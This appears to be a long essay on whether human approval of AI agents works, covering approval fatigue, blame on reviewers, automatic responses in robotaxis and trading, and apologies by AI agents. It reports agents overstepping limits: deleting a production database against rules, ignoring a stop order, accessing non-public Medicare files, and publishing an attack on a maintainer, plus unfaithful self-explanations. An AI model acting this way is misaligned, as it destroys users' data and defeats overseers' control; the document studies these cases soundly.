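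Approval fatigue comes from repetition. After approving forty harmless requests, a person expects the next one to be harmless too and stops reading. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Unless the company randomly chose when the dangerous prompt appeared, part of this drop could reflect differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't. Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because testers failed to refuse about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

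The usual remedy for fatigue is to ask less often. Yan tested this by letting 35 participants first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but when a prompt for an unwanted act appeared, participants approved it 67% of the time, against 40% among people who decided on each act individually. Setting the rules may have made them feel already protected. Yan treats the comparison with caution because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. People in all the groups reported feeling in control, including those who had blocked the least.

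### What users do with real agents

The best usage data on approvals is self-reported by Anthropic and mostly concerns programming with Claude Code. In August 2026 the company reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but the figure alone can't show this. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which is stronger evidence. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts, when the user still has an opinion about how to do it. Users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, but they have at least read it.

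Many users eventually switch approval off. Anthropic found in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy that new users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. By June, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt.

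Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who have used it about ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching for trouble. That may be right, but none of the common reasons for interrupting is specifically about preventing harm. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may still prevent harm.

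Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring agents suits programming better than most work, because people can test and compare code before releasing it. The supermarket can't test an apology by sending it to half the town first. Human involvement of some kind also fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds.

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several Anthropic plans have by default used the automatic checker instead of asking the user, a change Anthropic justified with its findings. Among sessions that its safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful act that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the checker. Users had presumably chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also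 sells more when agents run for longer, which is a reason for somebody else to repeat the study.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, readily believes that constantly asking people for confirmation fails. But he notes that the checker still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

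### Who takes the blame

Suppose Ruth approves the apology email on her phone at 6.40 in the morning. The agent has told her that it "confirmed contamination in the batch". She hasn't seen the sensor's history and doesn't know that Owen distrusts the sensor. When the supplier complains, the company replies that a manager read the email and approved it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in Ruth's position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest human. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but its light in the control room went out because the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators who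 had misread the situation.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But her job was to watch the car for hours while nothing went wrong, and accident investigators criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention this produces.

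Experiments on blame partly support Elish. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, people blamed the human more. An approver who misses an agent's error is in this second situation.

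In four experiments with 1,045 participants, reported in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), Peng Liu and Yong Du found that people judged the same crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human did. But those crashes had a single cause, and people seem to blame the machine less when a human could have stepped in.

People may blame that human even when there was no realistic chance to step in. Mads Arnestad and colleagues report in *The Existence of Manual Mode Increases Human Blame for AI Mistakes* (2024) that people blamed a user more when the machine had a manual mode, even when the user had no time to switch to it. By the same logic, giving Owen a stop button he can't reach in time would lead people to blame him more without making anyone safer.

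Agreeing with a mistaken AI does little to excuse a human reviewer. For a 2025 study of radiologists' perceived liability, Michael Bernstein and colleagues showed 1,334 US adults a hypothetical lawsuit over a missed diagnosis. About half read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. In that group, 56.3% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% sided with the patient. Because overruling a correct AI makes people more likely to side with the patient, a cautious radiologist would learn to accept an AI's positive findings whenever in doubt, which a reviewer is not supposed to do.

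Most of these cases are hypothetical and involve cars or hospitals. The jury in the Florida crash decided a real case and blamed the driver more than Tesla, but that driver had reached for a phone. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment about a manager who approved an agent's email.

### Green's objection to review duties

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that policies requiring human oversight do damage before anyone needs a scapegoat. He examined 41 of them for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, but that the policies still let agencies adopt faulty or controversial systems and point to the human as the safeguard.

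Relying on Ruth's review could leave the supermarket's customers worse off. Without a reviewer, a sensible company would let the agent write only to staff, so no bad email would reach a customer. With Ruth reading everything, the company feels safe giving the agent access to the customer list. If the agent then drafts ten bad emails a year and Ruth catches six, which is about the rate in Yan's experiment, four reach customers even though she has done a decent job.

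Green would still allow human involvement in such decisions, but he wants an agency to first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say on whether to go ahead. The laws that require "meaningful" human review mostly impose the duty first and leave the question of whether it works for later.

His objection is weaker where the company would have connected the list anyway. In that case Ruth's six catches are a pure gain, and it would be odd to give them up because she misses the other four. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude more narrowly from their programmers that leaving final approval to the user isn't enough to make the user meaningfully responsible. A company could accept that and still want the approval, provided it doesn't treat the approval as a transfer of blame.

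### When review works

Supporters of human approval can reply that most of these experiments tested review under bad conditions. They wouldn't expect a tester to catch much on the fiftieth prompt about somebody else's code. They would want reviewers to have few requests, information from outside the agent, enough time and real power to refuse. The evidence that these conditions help is uneven.

**Few requests** may help approvers catch mistakes. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports this, as does the much higher rejection rate for plans, but Yan's result with standing rules is evidence against it. Bad requests would also still be rare. Airports deal with rarity by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see something suspicious fairly often and the airport can measure how many they miss. The supermarket could similarly send Ruth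 planted bad drafts, perhaps often, because in the programming study an obvious failure seemed to make people more attentive only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

**Independent information** has the best support. Hossain and colleagues gave reviewers facts from a separate recorder that never used the agent's own description of what it had done. Adding the exact details of the request reduced unsafe approvals from 55% to 43.3%. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events reduced them to 32.5%. A fourth version presented the same facts but connected the relevant ones, for example by stating that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and unsafe approvals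 fell to 24.2%. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Reviewers also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

Whether approvers catch mistakes depends a good deal on where their information comes from. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, who was ordering a pizza, added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two. In a later study, a better display helped 12 people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's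 process had looked reasonable. A phone call to Owen would therefore help Ruth more than a tidier summary from the agent.

Programmers who found a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the defect. In the approval experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with the plain prompt and 33 with the joined-up evidence. The researchers didn't assign people more or less time, so these results don't prove that more time makes reviewers more accurate. They do suggest that carefully reviewing a few requests takes little time. At 33 seconds each, three requests a day would take Ruth less than two minutes.

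**Power to refuse.** *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to trick users, for instance with hidden terms or defaults that favour the seller. People supervising an agent fell for the tricks less often in 14 of 16 tasks, mainly because they stopped the agent when it did something they hadn't expected. Yet 66% said afterwards they had noticed no tricks. A reviewer who can easily refuse doesn't need to work out what is wrong, but will abandon some tasks that would have been fine.

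An approver's refusal also has to stop the agent. Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, told her agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails and continued after she told it to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists other incidents in which the agent had finished a consequential act before anyone could reasonably react. Pressure from an employer can also make an approver less willing to refuse. If the director asks Ruth for an explanation every time she holds something back, but never when she approves, she will learn that he wants her to approve.

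Knowledge of the subject also helps reviewers catch mistakes. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each, but the direction is what one would expect. Farah, who knows how long yoghurt survives at eight degrees, is a better reviewer of a contamination claim than a manager who knows how to write to customers. How often a person already used agents made no difference.

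### A test in real shops

These experiments ran in simulations or on code and lasted minutes or hours, so they can't show how well a manager reviews public statements and robot movements after six months of mostly harmless requests. The two sides disagree about this, and a supermarket chain could measure it.

An experiment could use 50 shops that run the same agent. In 25 of them, chosen at random, a person would approve every outgoing message and every robot job. In the other 25, software would limit what the agent can do, and a person would see only the exceptions. Once a month, researchers would plant one bad act in each shop, such as an email that accuses a supplier based on one sensor reading, or a robot job that starts while a mannequin is standing in the aisle. The email server would hold the planted message so that no customer receives it, and a separate controller would stop the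 robot before it reaches the mannequin. Managers would know that such tests happen, but not when.

After six months, each group would have faced 150 planted acts. That is about enough to distinguish a system that stops 60% of them from one that stops 75%, though the chain would need somewhat more because each manager's decisions tend to be similar. The researchers would also count the good acts that people or software blocked, the hours managers spent, and the delays, which are harmful when the yoghurt really is bad.

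The result for the sixth month matters more than the average. If the shops with full approval still stop clearly more of the planted acts than the shops with limits by then, the case for having a person approve every step is much stronger than it is now. If they stop fewer, the extra approvals are mostly a formality. The experiment could also require half of the managers in each group to get one fact from a source other than the agent, such as a temperature Owen has taken by hand, before they approve anything. This would test whether independent information helps with the kind of act where a mistake is hardest to undo.

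Researchers could test Elish's claim in the same shops. Whenever a manager approves a planted act, they could show the file to mock jurors and ask them to divide the blame between the manager, the company and the developer. Some managers would have been given the hand-taken temperature, and others only the agent's summary. If the jurors blame both groups equally, a company can pass its blame to a manager without giving her a way to catch the error.

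## When an automatic response limits harm and when it adds to it

Human review takes time even when the reviewer catches every mistake, and some hazards get worse while an agent waits. For years, companies that run driverless cars and trading systems have had to choose between letting the system act and having it ask a person first, and investigators have reconstructed some of their failures almost second by second.

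### The car that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing against the light, knocked her into the next lane and fled. A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was in that lane. It hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her 20 feet.

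Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, explains the second movement in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that locate objects could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision, but it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after this kind of side collision. It was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't classify the spot as a place to stop.

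The car stopped for good only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, since a car standing in traffic can cause another crash. Cruise had also faced public criticism for cars that stalled and blocked streets, and Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that this may have influenced the design. He argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff. A few seconds' wait in the lane would have done little harm. Staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving, and one operator recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet.

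Exponent doubts that the taxi could have avoided hitting her, while Koopman thinks prompt braking would have prevented the collision. They agree about the dragging, since Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

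### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had the opposite problem. Its system didn't stop automatically when it should have.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that turned it on. The function originally kept a count so that it would stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counting code in 2005 and never retested the rest of the function.

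When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and kept going. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10%, so some people who had never dealt with Knight paid too much and others got a bargain.

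People at Knight had plenty of warning. From about 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the disused function, but nobody had set them up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9.30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control used that limit to block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

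The technicians then tried to find the cause and repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. They could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, and software could have disconnected it sooner. The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.

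Knight, which had by then merged with a rival, GETCO, paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its software installation, trading limits and response to incidents. The case was the first the SEC brought under its market access rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The rule dated from 2010, so Knight already had a legal duty to control such errors when it made them. In 2014 the SEC adopted further rules on testing and backup systems for exchanges and clearing houses, but they don't cover most brokers.

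### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before going. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

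This worked for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began arriving much faster than usual, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for replies. Waymo (2026) told the regulator that it suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Not all of these stops involved dark signals, and in more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself.

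The remaining stops caused serious disruption. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. (The authority also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking stops for cars.) KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and that emergency workers once waited 53 minutes on hold. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the mayor said he had called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

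A small surge can produce such delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 44 arrive. The queue grows by four a minute, so after 55 minutes 220 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait five and a half minutes. The same staff could keep up with 38 requests a minute. These figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car.

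Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which suggests they could usually manage. Waymo's filing doesn't include how often a remote worker told a car not to go, a figure needed to judge whether the checks were worth the trouble. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Koopman called the stall an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. He told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

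Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a whole district as having no power, so that the cars there send fewer requests. This seems the right kind of fix, because when several hundred cars send requests about the same blackout, one answer from staff should cover them all.

### How a response makes things worse

Cruise's software made two separate mistakes that night. It misread the collision, and its response was designed for ordinary collisions. The supermarket's agent could similarly mistake a failed cabinet for a bad batch of yoghurt. It would then clear away one brand, the usual response to a bad batch, and leave the equally warm milk and cream on sale. Perlo and colleagues warn of a related error in robots whose models combine vision and language, in which the model misidentifies an object and then produces a plausible but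 unsafe plan based on the mistake.

A response can also repeat because it doesn't remove its trigger. At Knight, one part of the system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. In the shop, removing the yoghurt doesn't cool a broken cabinet. The sensor still shows a high temperature a minute later, so the agent may clear the next brand, and then the next, or send the apology again. A limit of one response per incident would prevent this, provided the software doesn't count every reading as a new incident.

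When several automatic systems react to one another, a small error can grow even if nobody makes another mistake. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a book about flies on Amazon for more than $23 million. One seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times a rival's, and the rival's software set its price at 0.998 times the first seller's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. The supermarket's email could start a similar loop. If agents at other shops read about the contamination and withdraw the yoghurt too, the first agent may treat their withdrawals as confirmation, even though nobody has tested the yoghurt.

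Machines also get in each other's way. During the power cut, some robotaxis blocked others, and a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that such a jam is difficult to clear if the company treats each car as independent. Perlo and colleagues describe how a group of robots could get stuck together and run into people as they try to free themselves. The same could happen on a small scale with two shelf robots in a narrow aisle.

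People can deliberately set off an automatic response once they know what triggers it. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a driverless car by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. They needed no technical skill, and the cars were stopping when something looked wrong, as their designers intended. Perlo and colleagues mention subtler methods, such as feeding false signals to sensors or arranging a scene so that a model misreads it. A rival of the yoghurt supplier would only need to send a few complaints from different email addresses. The agent should therefore give less weight to evidence that a stranger can easily fake, and asking for a receipt number would help.

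Clearing up can also destroy the evidence of what happened. After the Cruise crash, police let the company take the car away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. At 12.16 a.m., Cruise's press staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely straight after the impact, which they apparently believed. The full recording was ready at 2.14 a.m., but the system didn't notify anyone until 6.28. These details come from a report by a law firm whose clients were Cruise and GM, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out, so the report is unlikely to exaggerate the company's failings.

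In the supermarket, even moving the pots loses information. A pot from the back of the cabinet may have stayed cold while one at the front spoiled, and once the robots have put both in the same crate, nobody can tell which was which. The robots could photograph each shelf and label the crates before moving anything. This would add a minute or two and give the supplier a better chance of finding out whose fault it was.

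### When to act before asking

A rough calculation can help a shop decide which acts should wait. It needs four numbers:

- *p* is the chance that the hazard is real.
- *L* is the harm added by waiting for a reviewer, if the hazard is real.
- *C* is the loss that nobody can recover if the act turns out to be needless.
- *q* is the chance that the reviewer stops a needless act.

If the agent acts at once, it causes the loss *C* whenever the hazard isn't real, so the average loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it waits, there are two ways to lose. When the hazard is real, the delay costs *L*. When it isn't, the reviewer may miss the mistake and let the act through anyway. The average loss from waiting is therefore *p* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *C*. Comparing the two totals gives the rule. Acting at once is better when

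*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *C*.

The left side is the harm that acting immediately prevents, and the right side is the needless loss that review prevents. The rule assumes that review takes no resources and that the reviewer never blocks a justified act.

Suppose that *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.7, a higher value than most of the catch rates in the experiments on approvers. If the yoghurt is bad, an hour's delay in clearing the shelves would add $2,000 of harm. Clearing them needlessly would waste $2,000 of stock and sales. The two sides come to $1,800 and $140, so the robots should start. Delaying the apology email adds only $200 of harm, because the robots have already dealt with the yoghurt on the shelf, but a false accusation costs $30,000. The two sides are then $180 and $2,100, so the email should wait. The figures here and in the table are invented, and the table keeps *q* at 0.7 throughout.

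| Act | *p* | *L* | *C* | Harm avoided by acting at once | Loss avoided by review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the shelves | 0.9 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,800 | $140 | Act |
| Send the apology naming the supplier | 0.9 | $200 | $30,000 | $180 | $2,100 | Wait |
| Send a plain warning to people who bought the yoghurt | 0.9 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $2,700 | $140 | Act |
| Clear the shelves, with an unreliable sensor | 0.3 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $600 | $980 | Wait |
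| Clear the shelves, when Owen can check in three minutes | 0.9 | $100 | $2,000 | $90 | $140 | Wait |
| Clear the shelves in 1,000 shops at once | 0.9 | $2,000 | $30,000 | $1,800 | $2,100 | Wait |

Sending the plain warning automatically limits harm because it protects people who have yoghurt at home and accuses nobody. An automatic apology is dangerous because it could add to the harm. The agent should write two emails, since a single one would either delay the urgent warning or rush the apology.

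Suppose that over several years a good sensor gives ten alarms, nine of them real, so *p* = 0.9. If the sensor ages and adds twenty false alarms, only nine in thirty are real, and *p* falls to 0.3. The agent should then wait before acting even on the shelves. It can't work this out from the temperature reading, which looks the same either way. Somebody has to keep a count of past alarms or ask Owen.

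Whether to ask a person first depends on whether someone is there to answer quickly, as Waymo found when its replies slowed down. If the harm builds up evenly at $2,000 an hour, a three-minute wait for Owen costs $100, and letting him look first is better even with a good sensor. The automatic response becomes the better choice once the wait exceeds a little over four and a half minutes. A shop can't assume that the delay it measured on a quiet day will hold when many alarms go off at once.

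By the same calculation, Cruise's design was wrong. Pulling over may have been right after most side collisions, but the remote staff needed only seconds and a needless movement could kill someone. For Knight, the calculation supports an automatic halt. If each minute of delay costs $10 million and a needless halt costs $1 million, the firm should halt the router at once whenever the chance of a fault is above about 9%, even if a perfect reviewer is a minute away. Halting by mistake usually does less harm than continuing by mistake, but not always, since a stationary taxi can block a fire engine.

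### Where the rule can mislead

Relaxing the assumptions does not reverse the result for the apology. Suppose review costs $20 and the reviewer wrongly blocks one justified apology in ten, roughly the rate at which people turned down legitimate requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. If each blocked apology costs the shop $5,000 in goodwill, review costs an average of $470 ($20 plus $450 in lost goodwill). Adding the $180 brings the total to $650, still well below $2,100.

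The choice of whose losses to count matters much more. Most of the $30,000 falls on the supplier. If the shop counts only its own $2,000, the right side drops to $140 and, under the rule, the agent should send the accusation immediately. The shop would be behaving badly even though its arithmetic was correct. Making the shop liable for the supplier's loss is one way to include the other $28,000 in the calculation.

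The rule compares only sending the apology now with sending it after a check. A worse reviewer therefore makes acting at once look better, because there is less to gain by waiting. If the manager catches only one false apology in twenty, the right side is $150 and the email should apparently go out. But the shop can also forbid the agent to send it at all. Without a useful check, needless apologies cost an average of $3,000 each time the agent raises the alarm, so a justified apology would have to be worth more than about $3,300 before the shop should allow it.

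Errors that many shops share are harder to deal with. If 1,000 shops made independent mistakes, each could use the rule on its own, and the total loss would be a thousand times the average. A shared mistake doesn't by itself change that average, but it can make each needless act more expensive. A supplier can survive one shop clearing its yoghurt for a day. If 1,000 shops do it on the same morning, the supplier may lose a national contract worth $28 million, which adds $28,000 to *C* for every shop. Clearing the shelves was clearly right for a shop acting alone, but waiting is now slightly better, with an expected loss of $1,800 against $2,100 for clearing.

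Simultaneous alarms should also change the estimate of *p*. If cabinets in 1,000 shops appear to warm up within the same minute, a faulty software update is more likely than 1,000 broken cabinets, so *p* should fall. If customers in forty towns fall ill after eating yoghurt from the same batch, *p* should rise, and the shops should probably clear their shelves whatever it costs the supplier. A single shop's agent can't tell these situations apart, so the chain needs somebody who can see all the alarms together and call the supplier once. If a thousand managers called separately, most would wait hours to get through.

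## Whether an apology sent by an AI agent counts

A supermarket that sends the plain warning at once and holds back the accusation still has to decide whether to apologize and who should do it. Its agent can write an apology in seconds. Some people think a sick customer deserves an apology that quickly, while others think an agent's apology is worthless because nobody is sorry. Considering the parts of an apology separately resolves some of this disagreement, because an agent can supply only some of them.

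| Part of an apology | What the agent can supply alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| An account of what happened | Times, readings and messages from the logs | A judgment about the cause when the logs don't settle it |
| Acceptance of fault | The words | Somebody with authority to admit fault for the shop |
| Regret | The words | Somebody who regrets it |
| A promise of change | A change to a setting it is allowed to edit | Control over the agent's powers, and money for things like a new sensor |
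| An offer of repair | Refunds up to a limit the shop has set | Anything larger |

### The confession at PocketOS

After a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database in April 2026, the founder, Jer Crane, asked it why. He published its reply in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. The reply doesn't contain the word "sorry", but Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) reports that the agent apologised. Mallett also wrongly names Anthropic as Cursor's operator, which could mislead readers about which company owed PocketOS an explanation.

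The model explained its choice of deletion without any record of the calculations that had led to it, though the reply reads like a frank admission of fault. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next from the text it has been working on. When Crane asked his question, that text probably included the safety rules and the commands the agent had run, so the model could report which command it had sent and which rule forbade it, and anyone can check both. "I guessed" fits the rest of the conversation and may be right, but the model could have written an equally convincing explanation that was wrong.

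Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a simple example of this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school.

A model may also confess because somebody is angry with it. *Chatbot apologies* (2025), a philosophy paper, points out that chatbots are prone to apologise whenever a user expresses a grievance, even a groundless one. Crane had grounds for his grievance, but he also blamed others, mainly the cloud provider Railway, whose tokens gave full powers to whoever held them and which kept the backups in the same place as the data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised caution about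 the details because some of them came from the chatbot itself.

The agent's written confession did not repair the damage. Crane spent the next day helping car rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Crane and Railway say the data has since been restored (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane already had the agent's confession when he complained that Railway's chief executive hadn't called him.

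### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

People at OpenAI, not an agent, handled the company's response to a breach in Australia, but their first message was hardly an apology. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching spending on skin medicines in Victoria got into non-public files on a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It did not reach individual patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the service, on 10 September.

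TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* quotes the email, which reports "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity", recommends that the agency investigate, offers a briefing and ends with "Best". An outsider who had noticed a flaw in the website might have written much the same email. According to Entrevue, it went to a general inbox that staff checked only once a day.

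Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. On 28 September OpenAI published an apology, which Tilo (2026) quotes in *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches*: "We also should have handled our response better. We are sorry". The company admitted that the access should not have happened and offered support to the affected agencies, a taskforce with independent Australian experts, and credits from its cyber defence fund.

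On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon explained that staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and had wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*. He promised that OpenAI would now report breaches before it fully understood them, which outsiders can check when the next breach occurs. He also said that the week before, OpenAI had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

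OpenAI's apology eventually had all five parts, but it came only after the prime minister had spoken, so nobody can tell whether the company would have apologised otherwise. A two-line notice in August would have been a worse apology, but more useful to an agency whose website had a security flaw. Kwon conceded this when he told the hearing that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

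### Apologies on request

In early January 2026 several news outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for generating a sexualised image of two young girls. Grok wrote the apology after a user of the social network X told it to "write a heartfelt apology note". When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote one that dismissed the image as "just pixels". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reproduces both texts. xAI had posted neither and had been silent for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026).

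The remorseful version claimed that xAI was reviewing the failure, which Grok may have invented. Several days later, Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes, according to a WIRED count cited by Techdirt. X later restricted what Grok would generate on the network, but The Times (2026) found that the limits did not extend to Grok's own app or website. Reporters could have compared Grok's text with a real company apology. xAI itself had issued one in July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages, and had published revised instructions for the chatbot. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* described the company's excuse as flimsy.

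It is less clear who prompted the apology to Scott Shambaugh in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code, which he rejected because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him, and later posted an apology.

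The agent's anonymous operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported that people were criticising it, the operator answered only, "you should act more professional", according to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. That remark may have led to the apology, but the agent's full logs are not public. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

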